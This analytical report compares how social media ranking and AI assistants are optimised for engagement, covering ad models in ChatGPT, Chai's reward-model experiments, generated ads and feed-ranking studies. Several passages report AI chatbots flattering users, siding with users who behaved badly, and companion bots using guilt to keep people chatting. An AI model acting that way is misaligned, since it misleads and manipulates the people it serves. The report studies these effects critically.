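John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times made a prominent argument of this kind in late March 2026. As Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026) reports it, he argued that social media companies profit from attention and can blame users for what they post, and that their products pull people towards the fringes. He argued that AI companies' customers usually want facts, often for business decisions, and that the companies have to answer for errors, so their products pull people towards mainstream and expert opinion.

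Burn-Murdoch supported this with an experiment, which the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes and attacks in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users, told half of them what to believe on the basis of survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then estimated each user's opinion after the conversation as a weighted average:

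new opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as the political centre, a user who starts at 90 and talks to a chatbot at 55 ends at 83. If the chatbot flatters the user and takes a position of 85, the user ends at 89, which still counts as moderation. The formula moves a user away from the centre only when the chatbot is more extreme than the user. The experiment measures the position each chatbot took, but assumes that the chatbots persuade people.

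Rosen-Birch makes a related complaint about the 20% figure, which Burn-Murdoch took from a study in *Science*. The study tested models instructed to persuade people, so the figure doesn't show how much an ordinary conversation changes anyone's opinion. Rosen-Birch also objects that the analysis ignores sycophancy. For these reasons, the forecast of converging opinion deserves little weight, but the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

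The philosopher Dan Williams makes that argument without the simulation. He builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews, who according to Hvylya called language models an "epistemically converging" technology. Roper (2026) quotes Williams at length in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*. Williams thinks that a company hoping to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone has commercial reasons to avoid partisan or false answers, as well as a reputation to protect. Roper is less hopeful, because a few companies own the main models and the models' training data include the prejudices found on social media. They disagree about which way assistants push people's opinions. This bears on attention only indirectly, in that a company whose customers pay for correct answers has less to gain from long conversations.

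Feeds can have a different objective too. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a project in which outside researchers and Meta employees changed Facebook's ranking for volunteers. For several months, the ranking used what the volunteers said about their feeds as well as what they clicked. The aim was to rank for considered preferences, which are what people say they value when they stop to think.

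Facebook had already made a smaller change of this sort for everyone. In late 2017 it began showing fewer viral videos, and Zuckerberg told investors that this and related changes had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, so Facebook kept most of their time. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a system that generates replies, so the evidence that the objective matters more than the method covers only ranking.

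### Who pays for the assistant

The psychologists William Brady and Eli Finkel draw a gloomier conclusion from the argument about incentives. In their June 2026 opinion piece, *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they accept that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but note that researchers had designed those chatbots to challenge people with evidence. A company that earns its money from advertising has reason to do the opposite, because it needs people's time and people return to what pleases them. A series of ordinary design decisions therefore makes the assistant more flattering, without any advertiser having to alter an answer. They argue that Facebook became polarising in the same way, as a by-product of trying to raise engagement.

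Brady and Finkel write that "the issue is not the technology. It is the business model." But they also think that chatbots are a more potent version of social media, because chatbots speak in the first person, adapt as the user reacts and are trusted more than a feed, which is an argument about the method. Brady and Finkel therefore only partly hold the view that the objective matters more than the method. The same is true of anyone who thinks that advertising would be worse in an assistant than in a feed.

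Whether longer conversations earn more ad revenue depends partly on what advertisers pay for. If they pay $25 per thousand views, each view earns 2.5 cents, so a conversation with four ads earns twice as much as one with two. Google has moved toward showing ads later in conversations. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Multiturn Ads* found ads under third and fourth follow-up questions in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search.

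Payment per click has a different effect. Combined with limits on where ads appear, it gives OpenAI more reason to attract shopping questions than to prolong conversations about personal troubles. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) cites a New Street Research estimate that an advertiser might pay around $5 for a click in ChatGPT, though the firm now thinks this may be too high. At that price, one click earns as much as 200 views. OpenAI says advertisers in most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes. It also planned to keep ads away from health, mental health and politics, as The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported in January. A two-minute exchange about walking boots can then earn more than an hour-long conversation about a divorce, which earns nothing.

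That is some comfort, but Meta also sells ads largely on clicks and purchases, and it still works hard to increase time spent because every extra minute is another chance to show the right ad. An assistant's owner could reason the same way. The company also learns from an hour of talk about the divorce that the user will soon need a flat and a sofa.

### Advertising in assistants by late 2026

Sam Altman once said he disliked the idea of ads in ChatGPT, but OpenAI announced them in January 2026 and they were live in February. Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that, as of late October, the ads ran in 89 countries, had drawn more than 100,000 advertisers, and appeared only on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

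ChatGPT's ad revenue was running at $100 million a year after six weeks, according to Brady and Finkel, and OpenAI announced a rate of $1 billion a year on 31 August. That is about a dollar a year for each weekly user, so OpenAI does not yet depend on advertising. Fortune expects $2.5 billion in booked ad revenue for 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). Digiday cites data showing that only 43.4% of eligible American users see ads so far. In October OpenAI announced a test of ads beside the images that ChatGPT generates, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

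ChatGPT uses a ranking system to pick ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* summarises how OpenAI's engineers describe it. A model reads the conversation and writes search queries for things the user might buy. If someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand, the model might search for hiking shoes, even though the user never connected the two. The system then retrieves candidate ads, filters and scores them, and holds an auction among the best. It may also show no ad. If personalisation is on, the queries can draw on the user's past conversations, except for sensitive matters. A generated reply and a ranked ad can therefore appear on the same screen, each with its own objective.

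OpenAI says that ads do not influence answers. It also made a promise about the objective itself, writing in January, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." A columnist at Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this the hardest of its promises to keep. Benji Shomair, who runs the company's advertising and used to build Meta's ad business, ranks user trust first and advertisers last, according to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*. His ranking is a statement of intent. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* proposes that regulators require audits and separate the people who optimise ads from the people who train the model's behaviour. That would be a better safeguard, since outsiders could check it.

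Other companies have taken different approaches to ads. Microsoft's Copilot carried them before ChatGPT did. Google has had ads in AI Mode since May 2025. In March 2026 it wasn't showing them to people who had connected Gmail or other apps, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* reports that it has since begun testing them there. Brady and Finkel say that Google has told advertisers to expect ads in its Gemini assistant, and that Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads elsewhere. Anthropic has refused ads in Claude because they would create an incentive to increase use, and it mocked such ads in its Super Bowl commercials. Being free of ads seems to attract users, at least for now. Daily downloads of Claude peaked in mid-February at about 225,000, more than three times January's 63,000 or so, by Appfigures' count in AdExchanger's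 report.

### Subscriptions and approval without advertising

A subscription changes the incentive without removing it. Suppose an assistant costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for ten months and pays $200. If the company cuts cancellations to 8%, the average rises to twelve and a half months and $250. The company therefore has a strong reason to make people feel that they can't do without the product, but no reason to pad conversations, since longer ones use more computing and bring in no extra revenue.

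Companies that sell subscriptions may still try to increase use, because use predicts renewal. Netflix sold only ad-free subscriptions until 2022. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company judged changes by viewing time as well as cancellations, because viewing time correlated closely with retention. Many companion chatbots also sell subscriptions, and payments from lonely users can reward a company for encouraging dependence about as well as advertising can.

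Optimizing for approval can also mislead users when no advertiser is involved. OpenAI withdrew its over-flattering GPT-4o update nine months before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT. In a study reported by Semafor, chatbots judged disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and endorsed the user's conduct twice as often as human readers did. These cases count against Brady and Finkel's emphasis on advertising, but they fit the broader view that the objective matters more than the method, because approval is also an objective.

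### Questions on which the three views part

- When both aim at engagement, does a feed of generated items keep the same users longer than a ranked feed of human posts, in minutes and in thirty-day retention? Supporters of generation expect that it will, if not now then after more training.
- How much less do people watch a clip when they know that nobody made it and nobody else will see it? A platform could show the same clip with and without a named creator and a count of likes.
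- Do people stay with a general assistant once their question is answered, and does this change when the assistant starts the conversation? Defenders of ranking expect most people to leave.
- How much use does a feed lose when a company ranks it for considered preferences, and how much does an assistant lose when the company trains it for accuracy alone? The objective view needs both losses to be larger than the gap between a feed and an assistant with the same objective.
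- Does ChatGPT become more flattering, or do conversations become longer, in countries where ads have arrived than in countries still waiting for them? The staggered launch offers a natural comparison, provided that OpenAI releases the data.
- Do assistants paid for by subscription flatter less than free ones with ads?
- Over several months, do real users of assistants move towards expert opinion or become surer of what they already believed?
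- Does a reply written for one user suit that user better than the best existing post would?
- Can someone outside the company find out which objective it trained the system on?

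## Does optimising generated content hold people longer?

No company or university seems to have published an experiment that gave one group of users a ranked feed of human posts and another a feed of generated items, with both optimised for the same measure of engagement. Existing experiments are narrower. Some turned ranking off to measure how much time it added. Others, run by companies, added a reward model to a chatbot or put generated videos and titles into an advertising system. In one companion app, optimised generated replies held users longer than unoptimised ones, but it is not known whether they would hold users longer than a good ranker.

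### What ranking adds to a feed

In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, ranking added about 26% to time on Facebook. The experiment also covered Instagram, where the newest-first feed cut time by about 11%, so ranking added about 12% relative to that feed.

Facebook ran its own similar test in 2018, which became public in the leaked Facebook Papers. After about ten days, users without the usual ranking spent only 3% less time on Facebook, and the gap was still widening. This test kept some of Facebook's rules, such as those that keep a feed varied. The later test removed more of the system and lasted three months, and either difference could explain why it found a much larger effect. Neither analysis reported how many people stopped opening the app, so both are better evidence about time spent than about retention.

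A more recent experiment tested switching between ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users of X in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. X let users pick their feed, so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They could also analyse separately the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed and the 76% who had been using the ranked one. In all, 4,965 people finished.

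Among people used to the chronological feed, switching to ranking raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). That would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Among people used to ranking, switching it off lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that turning ranking on has a larger effect than turning it off.

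The index comes from survey answers, not from minutes recorded by the app. For example, 82.1% of the chronological-feed users who moved to the ranked feed said they used X no less than before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. About 15% of all participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so the measured effects are smaller than the effects of actually switching.

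People who moved to the ranked feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after switching ranking off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so ranking still affects it if the ranker introduced the user to some of those accounts. Experiments that switch ranking off for a few weeks therefore probably understate what years of ranking have added.

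People are not necessarily more satisfied with the feed that holds them longer. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers assigned Twitter users to either a ranked or a chronological feed. Those on the ranked feed used the site more and liked, commented and reposted more. Their satisfaction averaged 3.21, against 3.23 on the chronological feed, a difference well within chance. Both groups had been more satisfied (3.38) before they were assigned a feed, so people may have disliked being told which one to use.

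The newest estimate comes from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), which simulates a chronological feed on X and finds lower average engagement, spread more evenly across the accounts each user already follows. Simulated users see only accounts they have already reposted, so the model leaves out the strangers' posts that a ranked feed adds. Its result matches the field experiments on the direction of the effect but is weaker evidence about the size.

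### Chai's experiments with a companion chatbot

The only detailed published test of optimising generated text for how long people stay comes from a companion app. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on Chai, an app whose users talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbots ran on GPT-J, an openly available language model with six billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The company had trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

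The researchers used Chai's user records to build a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and labelled the replies automatically. One label showed whether the user kept talking, and another showed whether the user left the reply alone or pressed the button for a new one, which Chai calls a retry. They trained small reward models (124 million parameters) to predict these labels. The app then used best-of-N selection, drafting four replies to every message and sending the one a reward model scored highest.

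For the main test, the researchers randomly divided new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. A control group used the same chatbot with no reward model. The table gives each reward model's results relative to that group.

| What the reward model predicted | Messages per conversation | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
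| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The stated margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 12.1% and 30.3%, though it could easily explain the gap between 24.7% and 30.3%. A retry is close to an explicit judgement, because the user has looked at a reply and rejected it. A further message is more ambiguous, because the user may be answering a good reply or correcting a confusing one.

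All the retention gains grew over the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. This is evidence against a novelty effect, which would have faded.

These percentages are relative to a retention rate that the paper does not give, but the margins allow a rough estimate of it. If the margins are standard errors and each group had 10,000 users, about a tenth of the control group was still active on day 30. A 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%, or three more people in every hundred. If the groups were larger, the starting rate and the gain per hundred users were both smaller.

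Other tests measured only the length of conversations. Raising the number of drafts from four to eight made conversations 6.9% longer, and raising it from four to sixteen made them 13.6% longer. The second gain was about twice the first, close to the ratio of about 1.9 predicted by the bell-curve model from earlier in this report. There was no sign of over-optimisation up to sixteen drafts.

The company still stayed with four drafts, because doubling the number doubles the computing and can slow the reply. When the researchers deliberately delayed replies, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. On those figures, an added delay of a little over two seconds would cancel the benefit of going from four drafts to eight.

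Using ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while using a reward model ten times as large added about 5. This supports the earlier argument that a company with a big audience has an advantage that a better model can't easily replace.

Chai also tried training on approval. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. A model that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which was not distinguishable from zero, probably because a label that fits five in six rated replies teaches a model little about which draft to choose. The researchers reported no retention for these models, so the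 results don't establish that approval is the weaker goal. The retry label had also looked nearly useless until they measured retention.

### How far to trust Chai's results

The paper went online unfinished. One result is given as "X%", another has an X for its margin of error, and the text still contains a note asking for a sentence of explanation. The abstract claims that conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the paper's tables is 51%. A reward model with 124 million parameters, trained on the combined label, lengthened conversations by 28% in one test and by 37% in the next. The gap between these two results is nearly three times what the stated margins of error would suggest. This supports the warning by Irvine and colleagues that results from different weeks and times of day aren't comparable.

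Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because all the groups faced the same conditions. I would put some weight on the ordering in the table and little on any single percentage. Chai released the conversations and labels, so an outsider could retrain the reward models, but repeating the retention test requires access to Chai's users. No independent team seems to have tried something similar elsewhere.

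In a second test, published in 2024 as *Blending Is All You Need*, Chai's researchers Lu, Liusie and colleagues had the app pick at random among three chatbots of 6 to 13 billion parameters each time it replied. Over thirty days the mixture matched or beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention among Chai's users. The app didn't score drafts in that test. Variety may be part of what keeps people talking to a companion, and a reward model that always favours one style would reduce it. This result also comes from the company's own platform.

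The academic study *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) had 3,300 American adults chat with companions that answered a goodbye with guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. People stayed for up to fourteen times as many messages as after a neutral farewell, but they also became more inclined to stop using the app. The researchers wrote the tactics by hand, so the experiment didn't test optimisation, and it measured people's intention to leave, not whether they left. Still, like Chai's table, it suggests that a company can lengthen conversations in ways that do little for retention or even harm it.

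### Generated adverts on Kuaishou and Douyin

Chai used its reward model only to choose among drafts, while Kuaishou also used rewards to train its generator. Cheng and colleagues report A/B tests that measured how three successive changes to the advertising system affected revenue.

The company first replaced its older recommender with a generative one that still looked up existing videos, and revenue rose by 3.53%. It then adopted the separate codes for content and style, still without generating videos, and revenue rose by a further 0.90%. With the complete system, which added generated videos and reward training, revenue was 1.87% higher than with the generative recommender using the old codes.

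The researchers attribute the whole 1.87% to personalised video generation, but their own figures show that nearly half came from the better codes. The remaining 0.96% or so isn't purely from generation either, because the reward training also adjusted the recommender. Switching from one method of choosing existing videos to another therefore had more than three times the effect of adding generated ones.

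The 0.96% gain is not enough reason to call the generated videos a failure. It may be an average over all the adverts users saw, including those that people made. If generated videos filled one advertising slot in ten, that gain would mean nearly 10% more revenue from those slots. The company also started with a strong recommender that engineers had been improving for years, which makes large gains hard to find.

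The test provides no direct evidence of how long people watched. Advertisers pay for results such as purchases, and a clip that sends a viewer to a shop may raise revenue while ending the visit. Cheng and colleagues don't report the number of users, the test's duration or a margin of error, so an outsider can't judge how reliable the 0.96% figure is.

Most viewers probably didn't get a video made for them on the spot. The system predicts what a user wants in about a tenth of a second but takes about three minutes to make a video. If no stored video fits, it shows the nearest match and queues the missing video to be made later. The system therefore didn't have the loop of a few seconds that worried people in the earlier debate.

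Twenty people, including engineers, product managers and advertising clients, also compared the generated videos with those from an older automated pipeline. They preferred the new videos 52.9% of the time and the old ones 34.4%. The gap was much wider with three AI judges, at 70.1% against 28.7%. A company that relied on the AI judges alone would have overestimated how much people preferred the new videos. Neither comparison included adverts made by humans.

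*HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that changed only the titles of adverts in search results. The researchers sorted users into 256 groups by their past clicks and had a language model write titles for the groups most likely to care about each advert. An office worker might see a blender described as a must-have for busy professionals, while someone who cooks for a large family might see a title about its capacity. For each search, the platform's selection software chose between the new titles and the advert's existing ones.

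The design matches the earlier argument about the finite pool almost exactly, because the generator adds candidates and the ranker still chooses among them. Conversions (purchases and other results) multiplied by what advertisers bid for each one rose by 0.297%, and two related measures rose by about 0.5%. When a personalised title won the selection, the click rate was 1.789% higher than in the control group, where the software chose from the remaining titles. The click figure covers only cases where the software had already predicted that the new title would do better, so it overstates what personalised titles would do for adverts in general.

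These small numbers measure the value of adding information about the user, because the control group already had AI-written titles, including some written to fit the search. The company trained the title-writing model to imitate titles from a larger language model, with a click-prediction task to help it represent each user's interests, but never trained it to maximise clicks on its own titles. Chen and colleagues also used a strict filter to remove titles with invented claims, although they acknowledge that such titles may be better personalised. A company with a looser filter might have reported a larger gain.

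### AI help for people who post

Generated text also reaches feeds through people who use AI to write their posts. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) built a discussion site and recruited 680 Americans to use it in groups of five. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for up to ten minutes per topic. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four AI tools: a chatbot to consult, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

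The tools made people write more. Comments by people with the chatbot averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 in the groups without AI. People with the chatbot or the suggested replies were also more willing to join online discussions afterwards. But dislikes rose with all four tools. Participants didn't rate other people's comments as better with any tool, and they rated them as worse with the chatbot and the conversation starters.

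Participants in the groups with an AI tool also suspected more of the others of using AI. They guessed that between 37.7% and 43.6% were using it, compared with 13.8% in the groups without AI. A feed needs both writers and readers, and these tools seem to have helped writers while making the feed somewhat worse for readers.

The experiment can't show whether people would have stayed longer, because each discussion stopped at ten minutes. Møller and colleagues also didn't train the tools on anyone's reactions. Many participants complained that the AI text was generic, which better tools might fix. For this question, the experiment is mainly useful as a warning that people can write more while readers think less of what they write.

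### Sora and Vibes

Meta launched Vibes, a feed of generated video, inside its Meta AI app on 25 September 2025, and OpenAI released the Sora app, which had a similar feed, five days later. In both, users typed descriptions, the software turned them into short clips, and other users scrolled through the clips.

Sora passed a million downloads in under five days, although people in the United States and Canada needed an invitation to use it. But Appfigures, a company that tracks app stores, estimated about 1.2 million downloads in January 2026, 45% fewer than in December. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put the share of users still active after thirty days below 10%, compared with 30% or more for the most successful consumer apps. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

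This reflects badly on the idea that endless generated video holds people by itself. But it doesn't refute Karpathy's prediction, because Sora lacked the optimiser. OpenAI said at launch that it was not optimising the feed for time spent and had designed the app to encourage people to make videos. Other users wrote the prompts, so viewers chose among clips that weren't made for them, much as on TikTok but from a smaller pool. Video was also expensive to make, and a company can close a popular product that costs too much.

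Vibes came from Meta, a company with far more experience of holding attention. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that retention on Vibes looked good and that use was growing every week, but he gave no figures. This early remark to investors is weak evidence, and Meta would have good reason to publish a strong retention figure if it had one. In February 2026 Meta confirmed that it was testing a separate Vibes app.

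### Why the percentages don't compare

The next table lists the results side by side to make the differences between the tests easier to see, not to declare a winner.

| Test | Compared with | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ranking, 2020 | Newest posts first | Time spent | About 26% |
| Instagram's ranking, 2020 | Newest posts first | Time spent | About 12% |
| X's ranking, 2023 | Newest posts first | Survey index of engagement | 0.14 standard deviations |
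| Chai's reward model for both labels, 2023 | The same chatbot, one draft | Retention on day 30 | 30.3% |
| Kuaishou's full system, 2026 | A strong recommender of existing videos | Advertising revenue | 1.87%, about half from better codes |
| Douyin's personalised titles, 2025 | Existing titles, some by AI | Conversions times bids | 0.297% |

The third column is enough to show that these results can't be ranked. Nobody knows how many minutes of watching correspond to 1% of advertising revenue, and the answer probably differs between companies. Even the two gains that look most alike, 26% more time on Facebook and 24% longer conversations on Chai, aren't comparable, because users can have longer conversations but fewer of them. Suppose a Chai user normally has ten conversations a week of twenty messages each, or 200 messages in total. If a new reward model makes conversations 20% longer, at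 24 messages each, but the user now has only eight a week, the total falls to 192.

The starting points also differ. Facebook's 26% measures the combined effect of many years of engineering against a feed with almost no optimisation. Kuaishou's 0.96% is the gain from the latest step in a system that already had years of engineering behind it. In a hypothetical app, people spend 30 minutes a day when the newest posts come first and 38 minutes with ranking, and generated clips then add 20 seconds. Ranking has contributed about 27% and generation about 1%, but the next improvement to ranking might also have added only 20 seconds. Chai's comparison is closer to Facebook's, since it compared an optimised system with one that had no selection at all.

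The tests also involved different people. Chai followed new users, and most new users of any app leave within weeks. Facebook's volunteers were existing users who had agreed to take part in a study. Keeping three more people in every 100 raises retention by 30% if 10 would otherwise have stayed, but by only 3.75% at an established app where 80 would have.

Outside researchers took part in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, and the experiment on X had no company involvement. Chai, Kuaishou and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, reported on their own products. Companies rarely write papers about a generator that lost its A/B test, so the published gains from generation are probably larger than the typical result.

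### An experiment that would compare them

A short-video platform could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to four groups. The first would see human-made videos with little optimisation, such as a random selection of recent clips. The second would see human-made videos ordered by the platform's ranker. The third would see generated clips, in random order, from a model not trained on engagement. The fourth would see clips from the same model after training on engagement, with the ranker choosing among them. The ranker and the trained generator would both optimise for the same quantity, such as predicted watch time.

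With invented results, the average minutes a day might look like this:

| | Little optimisation | Optimised for watch time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made videos | 20 | 28 | 8 |
| Generated videos | 14 | 26 | 12 |

In this example, optimisation adds 12 minutes of viewing for generated videos and 8 for the ranked human feed, so people who call generation the stronger lever would be right. Yet the optimised human feed still holds people longer, 28 minutes against 26, so a company that wanted the most viewing time would keep it. Much of the public argument fails to separate these two results. The experiment would report both, and the difference between the two gains (4 minutes here) would directly measure how much more a company gets from optimising content it can generate.

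Measuring the effect on retention would need a large test. Suppose 40% of users normally remain after thirty days and the company wants to detect a difference of one percentage point between two groups. By the rule of thumb used earlier, each group needs about 38,000 users. The difference between two gains is noisier because it combines four averages, so detecting one point there takes about 77,000 users per group, or about 307,000 in all, which is a small experiment for a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users.

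A fair test would be hard to design, partly because a generated clip that only a few thousand people can see would have little social proof, whatever its quality. The platform could reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or groups of friends to the same version of the feed. It would also need to show generated clips both with and without an AI label, since some people scroll past anything marked as AI. The test should run for at least three months, with the generator trained several times on new reactions, because the case for generation rests on improvement over time. It would also help to record what each clip costs, since a company would not choose a generator that holds people two minutes longer a day at ten times the expense.

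A chatbot version of the experiment would be cheaper, since text costs little to generate. The comparison is also natural because, according to Irvine and colleagues, early social chatbots retrieved stored replies and later ones generated their own. One group would get the best of four newly written drafts, as on Chai. The other would get the best of many thousands of stored replies that suited earlier users in similar conversations. The same reward model, retrained until it was about equally accurate on new and stored replies, would choose for both groups, and the company would follow them for at least thirty days. Chai's 50 million recorded replies would be a reasonable store to start from.

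People open TikTok and ChatGPT for different purposes, which complicates comparing them. Researchers could offer randomly chosen people a free subscription to an assistant and record all their phone use. That would show whether the assistant reduces the time people spend on feeds, but it would not separate the effect of generation from the effects of price, habit and other differences between the two products.

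## What each method promotes when it is pushed hard

Optimising a feed or an assistant harder changes what people see as well as how long they stay. A feed optimised for engagement may fill with angry posts, and an assistant trained on approval may side with users who behaved badly. Researchers have measured both effects, but nearly all the work on feeds concerns engagement and most of the work on assistants concerns approval. Part of the contrast therefore comes from the signal a company chose to optimise rather than from the method.

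### Angry tweets that users did not want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 to install a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and covered the page so the user couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

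For each tweet, users judged which emotions the author expressed, which they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick the most striking of the 26 outcomes afterwards. The table gives the difference between ranked and newest tweets in standard deviations.

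| What users rated | Ranked minus newest |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
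| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Ranking increased anger most, but the accounts people chose to follow were already angry about politics. About 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones, and 46% expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 38%. Readers also felt slightly happier with the ranked tweets, so the ranking favoured emotion in general.

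The last two rows show that users wanted the ranked tweets barely more than the newest ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, ranking had made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, at least, the ranking held people's attention with material they would rather not have seen.

Milli and colleagues studied the feed at one point in time, and their volunteers were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also measured feelings right after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. In a three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in how people felt about the other party. Neither study could measure a slower effect, in which people learn that angry posts spread and write more of them.

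### Ranking by what users say they want

The researchers then used the ratings to build a different feed. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. Ties were common and were broken at random. If a user said yes to seven tweets and was indifferent to eight, the feed included those seven and three randomly chosen from the eight.

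When the researchers ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the feed showed fewer tweets from political opponents. Twitter's engagement ranking had shown people more tweets from the other side than the newest-first feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%), often in a form that annoyed them.

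This trade-off may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more of their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform choosing among 1,500 candidates could probably find more civil tweets from the other side, if people write them.

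X still had a similar gap in autumn 2024. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users which values mattered to them, such as caring for others, tradition or security. They used a language model to label the values expressed by posts in the users' feeds, then correlated each user's order of values with the order in which X promoted them, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users followed and −0.15 for posts that X's ranking promoted.

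The gap was wider for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly above zero. Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply in order to disagree. In 2023, X weighted a predicted reply far more heavily than a predicted like, so a user who argued with a post could expect to see more like it.

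That explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are limited. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They call for an experiment to test the mechanism directly.

### What better news costs a platform

Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated how much engagement a platform would lose by favouring more credible news. He studied Reddit's largest politics community, where people post news articles and argue about them in the comments. He measured engagement by comments and quality by the credibility rating of an article's publisher.

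Top posts get more comments partly because they are better and partly because they are at the top. To separate the two effects, the study took the formula for the score that decides a post's position from a public copy of Reddit's code. It then compared posts with almost the same score, because which of them sits higher is close to chance. Moving from second place to first brought 43.6% more comments.

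The next step was a model of each user's behaviour:

P(user comments on a post) = P(user sees it at that position) × P(user comments, having seen it)

Only the first part depends on a post's position; the second depends on the user's taste for publishers of a given credibility and political slant. Using both parts, Moehring could reorder the posts and calculate which users would comment on which posts.

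Under a ranking that maximised each user's engagement, people who usually commented on credible publishers continued to do so, while people who usually commented on less credible ones saw and discussed even more of them. This ranking therefore does the most harm to users who already read the worst sources.

A ranking designed only to raise engagement with credible publishers reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise reduced them by 2.0% and raised the average user's share of comments on credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. Removing personalisation reduced comments by about as much as the compromise did, but barely improved the news people discussed. This fits the view that the objective matters more than the method, since the compromise still ranks posts for each user and changes only the objective.

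The calculation assumes that people's tastes and publishers' habits stay fixed, though both might change. Credible publishers can also print false stories. Still, this is one of the few estimates of what a better feed would cost, and a profitable platform could afford that amount.

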